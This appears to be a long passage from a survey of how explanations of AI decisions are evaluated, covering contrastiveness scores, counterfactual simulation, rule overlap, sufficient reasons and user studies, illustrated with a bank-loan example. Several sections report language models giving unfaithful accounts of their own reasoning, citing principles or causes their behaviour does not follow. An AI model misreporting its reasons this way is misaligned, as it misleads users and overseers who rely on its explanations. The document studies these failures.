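Researchers can also test an explanation after deleting the answer from it. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about images. The intended users can't see the image, for example because they are blind, and have only the explanation to rely on. The paper's score compares the chosen answer with explicit alternatives, as contrastive attributions do for a language model's next word.

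A language model first masks every mention of any of the possible answers in the explanation $E$, which gives a masked text $P$. It then turns the question and each possible answer $a_j$ into a statement $h_j$. Finally, an entailment model estimates the probability that $P$ entails each statement. With $h_0$ as the statement for the chosen answer, the score is

$$\text{contrastiveness}(E) = \frac{\Pr(P \text{ entails } h_0)}{\sum_j \Pr(P \text{ entails } h_j)}$$

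The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because a text can support several answers at once. Here is how the formula would treat three letters from our bank, all of them explaining a refusal:

| Content of the masked letter | Refuse | Refer | Approve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, short residence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Low income, short residence, recent default | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
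| Thanks for applying | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

The first letter strongly supports refusal, but it supports referral just as strongly, so its score is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. Mentioning the default rules out referral and raises the score. The third letter gives no reason, yet it has the best score because the score depends only on the ratio. An evaluator should therefore also check that the first probability is reasonably high. The score also depends on the number of answers. A text that supports all of them equally scores 0.33 with three answers and 0.1 with ten.

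In one of He and colleagues' examples, a model answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon. Its explanation mentioned the sun's position, the shadows and a clock on a building, but not the time on the clock. The entailment model gave "noon" a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" 0.72, for a score of 0.57.

Masking the answers leaves the phrasing around them visible. If we masked the word "contradiction" in an e-SNLI explanation, the phrase "can not" would still reveal the label.

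He and colleagues tested whether explanations of correct answers score higher than explanations of wrong ones. They took 500 questions from each of three datasets and had LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o answer them. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about photographs, VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and MMMU-Pro has questions from many academic subjects. The table gives the average score of explanations for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones.

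| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness × visual fidelity | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms. The simulatability score is based on work by Hase and colleagues. Contrastiveness did much better than the other single scores on A-OKVQA and slightly worse than simulatability on MMMU-Pro. On VizWiz, it distinguished correct from wrong answers no better than chance. He and colleagues attribute the poor VizWiz results mainly to the dataset, which marks some valid answers as wrong. VizWiz also has no list of possible answers, so a language model generated the alternatives, and the contrastiveness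 score depends on how plausible those alternatives are.

As a measure of confidence, contrastiveness had an average calibration error of 0.254, lower than simulatability's 0.347 but still large. With an error of 0, answers with a score of 0.7, for example, would be correct 70% of the time.

He and colleagues also asked people to judge whether a model's answer was correct without seeing the image. On A-OKVQA, showing people the product of the visual fidelity and contrastiveness scores next to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. It also lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Contrastiveness alone lowered that rate by only about 2 to 4 points, so most of the reduction depended on combining it with visual fidelity.

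### Predicting answers to related questions

We can test whether an explanation describes the model by checking whether it helps readers predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the output for the input being explained, from counterfactual simulation, in which the reader predicts the output for a changed input. Leakage is mainly a problem for forward simulation, because a letter revealing that the bank refused one applicant doesn't reveal what it would decide for another.

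*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

To score an explanation, a language model writes several related questions. For each one, a reader decides whether the explanation implies an answer, and the evaluator discards the questions for which it doesn't. If $C^*$ is the set of questions that remain, $h(x')$ is the reader's prediction for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer, then

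$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

Generality measures how varied these questions are. With $\alpha$ as the similarity of two questions, from 0 to 1,

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over all pairs in } C^*$$

Suppose the bank explains that its model refuses everyone who earns less than $50,000, and we test this on five other applications. Four of the applicants earn less than that, so we predict refusal. The fifth earns $60,000, which the explanation doesn't cover, so we leave that application out. If the model refuses three of the four, the precision is 0.75. If the four applications have an average similarity of 0.6, the generality is 0.4.

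We couldn't predict anything from the credit-profile letter, so $C^*$ would be empty and the precision undefined. An evaluator who skipped such cases would never penalize the most generic explanations, so it makes sense to also report the share of related questions that readers could answer. That share was about 59% in Chen and colleagues' main dataset of yes-or-no questions.

The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old. Precision on the yes-or-no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said that a BLT was hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, but then denied that pork belly was hard to find there. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.02), although the raters agreed with each other moderately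 well (0.38).

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers do with no explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) measured this for GPT-4 with 28 participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants predicted the model's answers with 61.4% accuracy without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could well be due to chance, since each condition had only 700 predictions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations drew attention to a detail that sounded relevant but didn't determine the model's answer, and a few participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one as a result.

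### Results for newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted what each would say about a similar case from the same dataset, one that differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues report the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

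$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 10/30, or about 33%.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The benefit ranged by subject from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. An NSG of 100% is usually impossible because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B's NSG was 35.6%, and someone who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

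Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which the average also doesn't show. The rate was highest for the smallest models, but it was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Results are less encouraging for open-ended conversations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behavior in models' responses to real users, then edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A good explanation of the original mistake should let a reader predict that renaming the parameters would make it rarer.

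Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own odd behavior. Other models then read the explanations and predicted which edits would change the behavior. These readers predicted no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone, and descriptions of a network's internal features didn't help either. The researchers then trained the two models on explanations from their investigations. The new explanations were more specific but still unreliable. They helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the edits presented with confidence often had no effect.

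Karvonen and colleagues think the two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. A patient description has about a dozen features, and the explanation can mention any of them, while a long conversation has many possible causes. They also cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with a planted hint but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

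Their experiments also produced a clear case of a generic explanation. The test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added at the end. In half of the cases, the opinion had changed the model's verdict, and in the other half the model gave the same verdict without it. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to explain the verdicts after reading the conversations, cited the user's opinion in all 300 cases, so it was right half the time. Each explanation names a definite cause and would seem reasonable on its own, but comparing them shows that they don't distinguish the cases where the opinion changed the verdict from those where it didn't.

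### A definite reason that misreports the model

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. An explanation that singles out one answer can be unfaithful too. Chen and colleagues took questions that GPT models had answered correctly and made the models write explanations for the answer they had *not* chosen. These explanations argue for one answer, so they would probably score well on label recovery. But when people used them to predict the models' answers to related questions, precision was only 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for normal explanations.

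Models also do this without being made to. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This explanation clearly supports continuing over swerving and also implies what the model should do in similar cases. But when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle it cited doesn't alone explain why it continued the first time.

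An explanation that predicts well may not report the model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide, but explanations from a model without that knowledge still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. In a related test, Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict the effects of edits. They found no sign of private knowledge, since each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

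The choice of related cases can also make a false explanation look correct. Suppose the bank's model uses only postal codes, but its letters give low income as the reason for rejection. Among ten similar applicants, income and postal code might lead to the same prediction for eight, because poorer applicants tend to live in the areas that the model marks down. A reader who believed the letter would predict those eight decisions correctly, and only the other two would reveal the error. Mayne and colleagues take related cases from real data, which keeps the cases realistic but also preserves such correlations. Changing one feature at a time would separate income from postal code, but Mayne and colleagues object that this fails to test whether an explanation captures how features work together.

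## Clarity as a single rationale for each case

An explanation can fit only one answer and still leave readers unsure of the reason for it. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, and an applicant has both. A letter that cites "our income and credit rules" fits only a refusal, but the applicant can't tell which rule led to it, or whether either alone would have been enough.

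*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) calls an explanation unambiguous if it provides "a single, deterministic rationale" for every prediction. The definition by Markus and colleagues also requires similar rationales for similar cases. Nauta and colleagues treat clarity as a matter of presentation. Their consistency and continuity properties cover parts of the other two definitions, but none of their twelve properties requires a single rationale, so a method that always gave the same two reasons for the same case would be perfectly consistent.

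In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) use "clarity" differently. Their explanations describe features inside a language model, and a description is clear if it is precise enough for someone to write texts that activate the feature.

### Rule overlap and cover

The method that Lakkaraju and colleagues propose, called BETA, imitates a model with if-then rules. Each rule has an outer condition that picks out a group, such as patients over 50, and an inner condition that predicts the model's output within the group. To measure unambiguity, they count how often rules overlap and how many cases the rules cover. If $r_i$ stands for all the conditions of rule $i$, and $D$ is the dataset, then

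$$\text{ruleoverlap} = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies } r_i \text{ and } r_j\}\big|$$

$$\text{cover} = \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies at least one } r_i\}\big|$$

Overlap should be low, so that no case has two rationales, and cover should be high, so that few cases have none. Suppose we describe the bank's model with three rules:

- Income rule: refuse anyone who earns less than $50,000 and has lived at their address for less than a year.
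- Default rule: refuse anyone with a recent default.
- Savings rule: approve anyone with more than $20,000 in savings.

Here is how they apply to six people:

| Applicant | Income rule | Default rule | Savings rule | Added to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | | | 0 |
| Ben | Refuse | Refuse | | 2 |
| Carla | | Refuse | Approve | 2 |
| Dev | | | Approve | 0 |
| Eva | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | 6 |
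| Finn | | | | 0 |

The overlap is 10 and the cover is 5. The formula counts each pair of rules in both orders, so Ben adds 2 and Eva, who satisfies three rules, adds 6.

Ben and Carla add the same amount, but their situations differ. Both of Ben's rules predict that the model would refuse him, so only the reason is in doubt, whereas Carla's rules predict different outcomes. When rules conflict like this, BETA uses the one that matches the model more often. Finn satisfies no rule, so BETA gives him the model's most common output for people whom no rule covers. His explanation would be that none of the rules applied, which is a very generic reason.

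A rule set can get a perfect score for overlap without distinguishing between applicants. The single rule "refuse every adult", for example, has an overlap of 0 and covers all six applicants. This rule is unlikely to be chosen because BETA also favors agreement with the model. It maximizes a weighted sum of agreement, cover, low overlap between rules, few conditions, and little repetition of features between outer and inner conditions. Overlap lowers this sum, but BETA may still choose a rule set with some overlap if it agrees better with the model.

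Lakkaraju and colleagues tested BETA on records of about 33,000 people labelled as depressed or healthy. They report an overlap of 1% to 2% and a cover of 95% to 98%. If those figures apply to the whole dataset, between about 660 and 1,650 people matched no rule. The researchers don't specify what total they divided the overlap by, and the percentage depends on that choice. In our example, half of the applicants satisfy more than one rule, but the overlap of 10 is 28% of the maximum of 36, reached if everyone satisfied all three rules.

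### How readers did with each kind of rule

Lakkaraju and colleagues also showed 33 people rules that approximated a five-layer neural network. Each person saw one randomly chosen kind: BETA's rules, an interpretable decision set (IDS, a plain collection of unordered rules), or a decision list. They answered five questions, such as whether they could be absolutely sure that a 65-year-old woman was healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true.

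| Kind of rules | Overlap | Cover | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETA | 1–2% | 95–98% | 94.5% | 160.1 seconds |
| IDS | 1–2% | 95–98% | 89.2% | 231.1 seconds |
| Decision list | 0 | 100% | 83.7% | 368.5 seconds |

The decision list is perfectly unambiguous by design, yet its readers were the slowest and made the most mistakes. In a decision list, the rules come in a fixed order, only the first one that matches applies, and a final "otherwise" catches everyone who is left. We could turn our three rules into such a list:

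1. If there is a recent default, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if savings are above $20,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if income is below $50,000 and the applicant has lived at their address for less than a year, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Now everyone has exactly one rule, but Ana's rule depends on a condition it doesn't state. The model refuses her because she has a low income and a short residence, and because she doesn't have enough savings to qualify under the line above. To work out what a rule means, a reader has to remember every rule before it and check that none of them applies.

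There are probably other reasons for the result too. BETA needed an average of about 10 conditions per rule to agree with the network 85% of the time, while the other methods needed at least 20, so the decision lists may have been harder to read. Length or layout must also explain why people did better with BETA than with IDS, since the two had the same overlap and cover.

The differences in accuracy also rest on few answers. If the groups were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, and the BETA group got about six more right than the decision list group and about three more than the IDS group. Lakkaraju and colleagues report no significance tests. The differences in time are larger, but we can't say how reliable they are without knowing how much individuals varied.

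In a further test, 11 people answered the same questions using BETA rules that the researchers had regrouped around the features in each question. A question about patients who smoke, for example, came with rules that started from smoking. The question therefore determined the focus of the explanation, as a stated foil does. The participants got 98.3% right and took an average of 78.3 seconds, about half as long as people with the standard BETA rules.

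### Which explanations count as clear

Markus and colleagues went through the main types of explanation and recorded which are clear by definition and which have a measure of clarity:

| Type of explanation | Of the whole model | Of a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model, such as a rule set | Clear, unless it can give several rationales | No measure |
| Attribution | Clear | Has a measure |
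| Examples, including counterfactuals | Clear | No measure |

For the middle column, they argue that a global explanation gives one rationale for the entire model. They make an exception for surrogates such as overlapping unordered rules, for which they recommend the overlap and cover measures.

By this reasoning, the bank could send every applicant the same list, with income first, savings second and length of residence third, and its explanations would be clear by definition. They would also be similar for similar cases, because they would all be identical. But an applicant would not learn whether their income was too low, or whether it counted against them at all. The list gives one rationale for the model rather than one for each case. The definition by Lakkaraju and colleagues is stricter because it requires the rationale to explain the prediction for every case, and a ranking of features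 doesn't explain any prediction.

Each available measure also tests only half of the definition. For attributions of single cases, Markus and colleagues point to a continuity test, which checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations but not whether each input has only one. Overlap and cover check for a single explanation, but two nearly identical applicants could fall under quite different rules without affecting either number.

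### Descriptions of features inside a model

Puri and colleagues study features, which are numbers inside a language model that change with the text it processes. Some come from single neurons, and others from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activity into a larger number of more specific parts. To explain a feature, researchers often show another language model the texts that activate the feature most and ask for a short description.

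To measure clarity, Puri and colleagues have a language model write new texts that fit the description. They then compare the feature's activations on these texts, $A_c$, with its activations on randomly chosen texts, $A_n$:

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2 \cdot \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_c > a_n}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1\,\right|$$

Suppose the activations are 4 and 1 for two new texts and 0, 0.5 and 2 for three random ones. The 4 is higher than all three and the 1 is higher than two, so the new texts win five of the six comparisons. The clarity is therefore |2 × 5/6 − 1|, or 0.67. The published formula doesn't account for ties. A feature that stayed at 0 for every text would win no comparisons and score |2 × 0 − 1| = 1, so an evaluator should count each tie as half a win.

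The score uses an absolute value because some features encode a concept by falling instead of rising. A description can therefore score 1 without stating the direction, which the letter about length of residence also omits.

In one example, a feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". New texts about belts didn't activate the feature, so its clarity was low. Two other measures, which compare the description with existing texts, were high. The description was accurate but not specific enough to be useful, so clarity in this sense is closer to being specific than to being unambiguous.

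It also doesn't require a single meaning. If a feature responds to both baseball and tax law, the description "baseball" could have a clarity close to 1, because texts about baseball would activate the feature. Puri and colleagues use a separate measure, purity, for whether a feature's strongest activations all fit the description. They calculated both for 1,000 features at a time from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024:

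| Features | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.66 |

The autoencoders' features had purer meanings than the neurons but less clear descriptions. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder to describe each one. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) applies their measure to descriptions in a structured language instead of ordinary sentences.

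### One decision with two sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) show in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that a decision may have several rationales, contrary to what the demand for a single rationale assumes. They define a sufficient reason as a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are, and that contains nothing unnecessary.

One of their examples is a college that admits people who passed its entrance exam and who also have at least one of three things: a previous application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. To find his sufficient reasons, we keep some of these facts fixed and try every combination of the others:

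| Facts kept fixed | Combinations of the other facts | Combinations admitted | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 8 | 7 | No |
| Previous application, work experience | 4 | 2 | No |
| Exam, previous application | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Exam, work experience | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Exam, previous application, work experience | 2 | 2 | No, one fact is unnecessary |

Greg therefore has two sufficient reasons, and nothing in the college's rule makes one of them the real reason. Changing one fact at a time wouldn't identify a single reason either. The college would still admit Greg if he lacked only his work experience or only his previous application, so only the exam would seem to matter.

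Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only if a decision has exactly one sufficient reason. Susan, a first-time applicant without work experience, was admitted because she passed the exam and has high grades. The decision on Greg has more than one sufficient reason, so they would not use "because" for it. Whether a single rationale exists can therefore depend on the applicant, even when the model and the explanation method stay the same.

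A method that always picked the alphabetically first reason could still meet Lakkaraju and colleagues' definition. The result would be single and deterministic, but it would give Greg a false impression of how the college decided.

A more honest way to give Greg a single rationale is to combine his reasons: he passed the exam and had either applied before or gained work experience. Darwiche and Hirth call this the complete reason, and each decision has only one, though it can be worded in different ways. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) shows that contrastive explanations also follow from it. Greg would have been rejected if he had failed the exam, or if he had neither applied before nor gained work experience.

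The complete reason can be enormous, even for a decision tree, where each input follows one path of yes-or-no tests to its output. That path is a single rationale, but it can include tests that made no difference. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, found that removing those tests often leaves many different sufficient reasons. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. The table gives the median number per case for trees trained on three other datasets. A contrastive explanation here is a smallest set of facts that would have to change for the output to change.

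| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Sufficient reasons of the shortest length | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants' risk of reoffending) | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Spam detection | 15,712 | 4 | 50 |
| Loans | 459 trillion | 3 | 157 |

Some of these reasons are probably equivalent. If a tree tests whether income is above $40,000 and whether it is above $50,000, the count treats the two tests as unrelated, even though passing the second implies passing the first. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) accounts for such connections and keeps one explanation from each group of equivalent ones.

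Audemard and colleagues suggest summarizing the reasons instead of listing them. Facts that appear in every sufficient reason are necessary, and facts that appear in at least one are relevant. In the COMPAS trees, the median case had 3 necessary facts and 16 relevant ones. One can also score each fact by the share of sufficient reasons it appears in. For Greg, the exam scores 1, and the previous application and the work experience score 0.5 each. These scores are a short attribution with a precise meaning, but they don't show which facts together form a sufficient reason.

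### When explanation methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

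The data scientists cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign, but 24 of them thought it was pointless to compare the scores themselves. Krishna and colleagues therefore based their measures on the top $k$ features. Suppose two methods explain our applicant's score for approval as follows:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income, −1.1 | Income, −0.9 |
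| 2 | Length of residence, −0.6 | Savings, −0.4 |
| 3 | Savings, +0.3 | Length of residence, −0.2 |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that the methods have in common, here 3/3. Sign agreement also requires the same sign, which leaves income and length of residence, or 2/3. Rank agreement requires the same position rather than the same sign, which leaves only income, or 1/3. Williamson and colleagues used the same formula as feature agreement to compare maps for two classes. A high value was bad there because the maps explained different classes, but it is good here because both attributions explain the same class.

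Krishna and colleagues compared six popular explanation methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had one of 0.001.

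Some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. In the COMPAS tests, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The bank's score, for example, adds 0.1 for every $1,000 of income and 0.05 for every month at the address. For an applicant with an income of $42,000 and ten years at the same address, the gradient ranks income first, because another $1,000 adds more than another month. Gradient × input ranks length of residence first, because it contributed 6.0 points to the score and income only 4.2. Both rankings are correct, even for someone who can read the bank's formula. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) goes further and holds that a "true internal reason" for a model's decision generally doesn't exist.

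This doesn't account for all disagreement, since methods can also be noisy or wrong. Someone who sees two conflicting attributions needs a way to tell why they conflict, and few people seem to have one. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the options, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. About a third of their stated reasons were that one method was better in general, for instance because its paper was newer. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favors plausibility over faithfulness.

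They also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. The figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two used a measure such as faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could spare users a difficult choice between conflicting explanations, but it changes the model rather than the explanation methods, and two methods that agree can both be wrong.

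Counterfactuals can conflict in the same way. Our original applicant could have got the loan with $10,000 more income, with 20 more months at the address, or with half of each, and all three statements are true. *Why Here and Not There?* (2022) notes that it is unclear which or how many counterfactuals a user should see, and that most approaches ignore the problem. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), even a single method can return several counterfactuals for the same model and case.

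### Showing one reason or several

The main argument for showing one reason is that people can't use hundreds. Audemard and colleagues accept that the full set of sufficient reasons is hardly intelligible when it is large, and the CFPB advises against listing more than four reasons for a refusal out of a similar concern. One reason may also be all someone needs. Greg is unlikely to care which of his two sufficient reasons got him in. An applicant who wants a loan can act on a single counterfactual, as long as they can make the change.

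However, a single sufficient reason can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. The applicant with a low income and a recent default could have been refused for either reason alone, so the only contrastive explanation is that both would have to change. A letter that mentioned only income would be true and give a single rationale, but raising that income wouldn't be enough to reverse the refusal.

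One reason can also hide a fault in the model. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town, so there are two sufficient reasons for admitting her:

| Reason | What it reveals about the college |
|---|---|
| Good grades and the exam | Nothing improper |
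| Good grades and a rich town | It favors some applicants for where they live |

The decision about Lisa was fair, in that the college would have admitted her wherever she came from. But the reason that mentions her town proves that the college would treat some other applicants unfairly. Among women with good grades who failed the exam, it would admit those from rich towns and reject the rest. If the college could choose which reason to give, it would presumably choose the one that mentions the exam.

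*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* argues that having many valid explanations is harmless, and can even be useful, when the person choosing one has the same goals as the person receiving it. But a bank and an applicant it has refused often have different goals, and requiring the bank to give one unambiguous reason does not stop it from picking the most convenient one.

Even a well-meaning bank may not know which reason an applicant needs. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the motivation for methods that generate a varied set of counterfactuals. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) also calls for a diverse set, and for changes that are feasible for the user. For our applicant, the extra income and the extra months would make a better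 pair than raises of $10,000 and $10,500.

A set of counterfactuals can still be short. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes collecting counterfactuals from several methods and discarding any counterfactual if another is better on one criterion and at least as good on the rest. If the criteria are the extra income and the extra months, a raise of $5,000 with 15 more months would be discarded, because $5,000 with 10 more months is enough. The three changes listed earlier would all stay, since each is better than the others in some respect, and the applicant could choose among them.

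*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can produce a single counterfactual that is enough to contest a decision. It suggests letting people query the model repeatedly with changes of their own, which would also make it harder for the bank to show only the explanations that suit it. But people would have to know what to look for. An applicant who suspects that the model marks down their postal code could enter a different one and see whether the decision changes, but someone who hasn't thought of this would probably keep trying different incomes.

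## How people read contrastive, generic and ambiguous explanations

An applicant might like the bank's letter, misunderstand it and still make a sensible choice about what to do next. Experiments with readers therefore need to measure preference, understanding and decision quality separately. Researchers usually measure preference with ratings of satisfaction or trust. They can test understanding by asking people to predict what a system will do, but many only ask whether people feel they understand it. A decision is good if it is correct, whether or not it agrees with the AI.

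Few studies measure all of this well. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and criticized researchers for concentrating on particular measures and for a lack of validation. Trust is especially hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

### Preference and trust

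*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares contrastive explanations with full ones. BDI agents are programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so software can take their reasons directly from their plans instead of estimating them.

In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts: the agent wants kitchen coffee, a staff card is available, it has its own card, a colleague whose office has coffee is out, it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, and it prefers its own card to someone else's. If we ask why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, only the parts about having its own card and preferring to use it remain, because the other four would be the same for either card. In a simulation with 1,000 random plans, the median length of the contrastive explanations stopped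 growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people and analyzed the answers of 104 participants. They read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. About a third saw full explanations, about a third saw contrastive ones, and the rest saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six situations.

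| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Higher in two situations, lower in two, no clear difference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Trust, median out of 5 | 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot, 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher in one situation out of six |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two situations out of six |

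The differences in trust were significant for both systems. The result for understanding is weak. The only significant difference there had a p-value of 0.041, and six independent tests on pure noise would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Participants also only reported whether they understood the system, and the study did not test their understanding.

People's preferences may have varied because the foils didn't always match what they were wondering about. In one situation where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone wondering "why flip it now?" would want to know. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

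People who saw full explanations had slightly lower median trust than people who saw none, though the difference was not significant. In two of the six situations, they were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

Two features of the design limit the results on trust. Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to different questions about trust didn't match, so the outcome being measured partly determined whose answers counted. Both systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so the study didn't test whether contrastive explanations help people distrust a system that deserves it.

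Brevity doesn't always increase trust either. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) tested explanations of a robot's route. People trusted the explanations less when they covered only the important parts of the route, even after being told that only those parts mattered for reaching the goal.

### Understanding a self-driving car

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) tested understanding more directly. In an online study, 101 people in the United Kingdom looked at 24 short sequences of pictures and imagined themselves as passengers in a self-driving car. Each person saw one of four types of explanation. In one sequence, another vehicle pulled out of a side road. The "What" explanation was that the car had stopped to avoid a collision. The "Why Not" explanation was that the car couldn't continue because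 the other vehicle had blocked its path, and that vehicles on a side road must give way.

Afterward, everyone took a 30-question quiz without explanations. Each question had four options, so guessing would give an average score of 7.5. People had to predict the car's next action, identify who had broken a traffic rule, and choose the statement that best fitted a scene. They also rated the explanations they had seen.

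| Explanation | People | Average quiz score | Average rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the car did what it did | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why it did not do something else | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What would happen if it did something | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What it was doing | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

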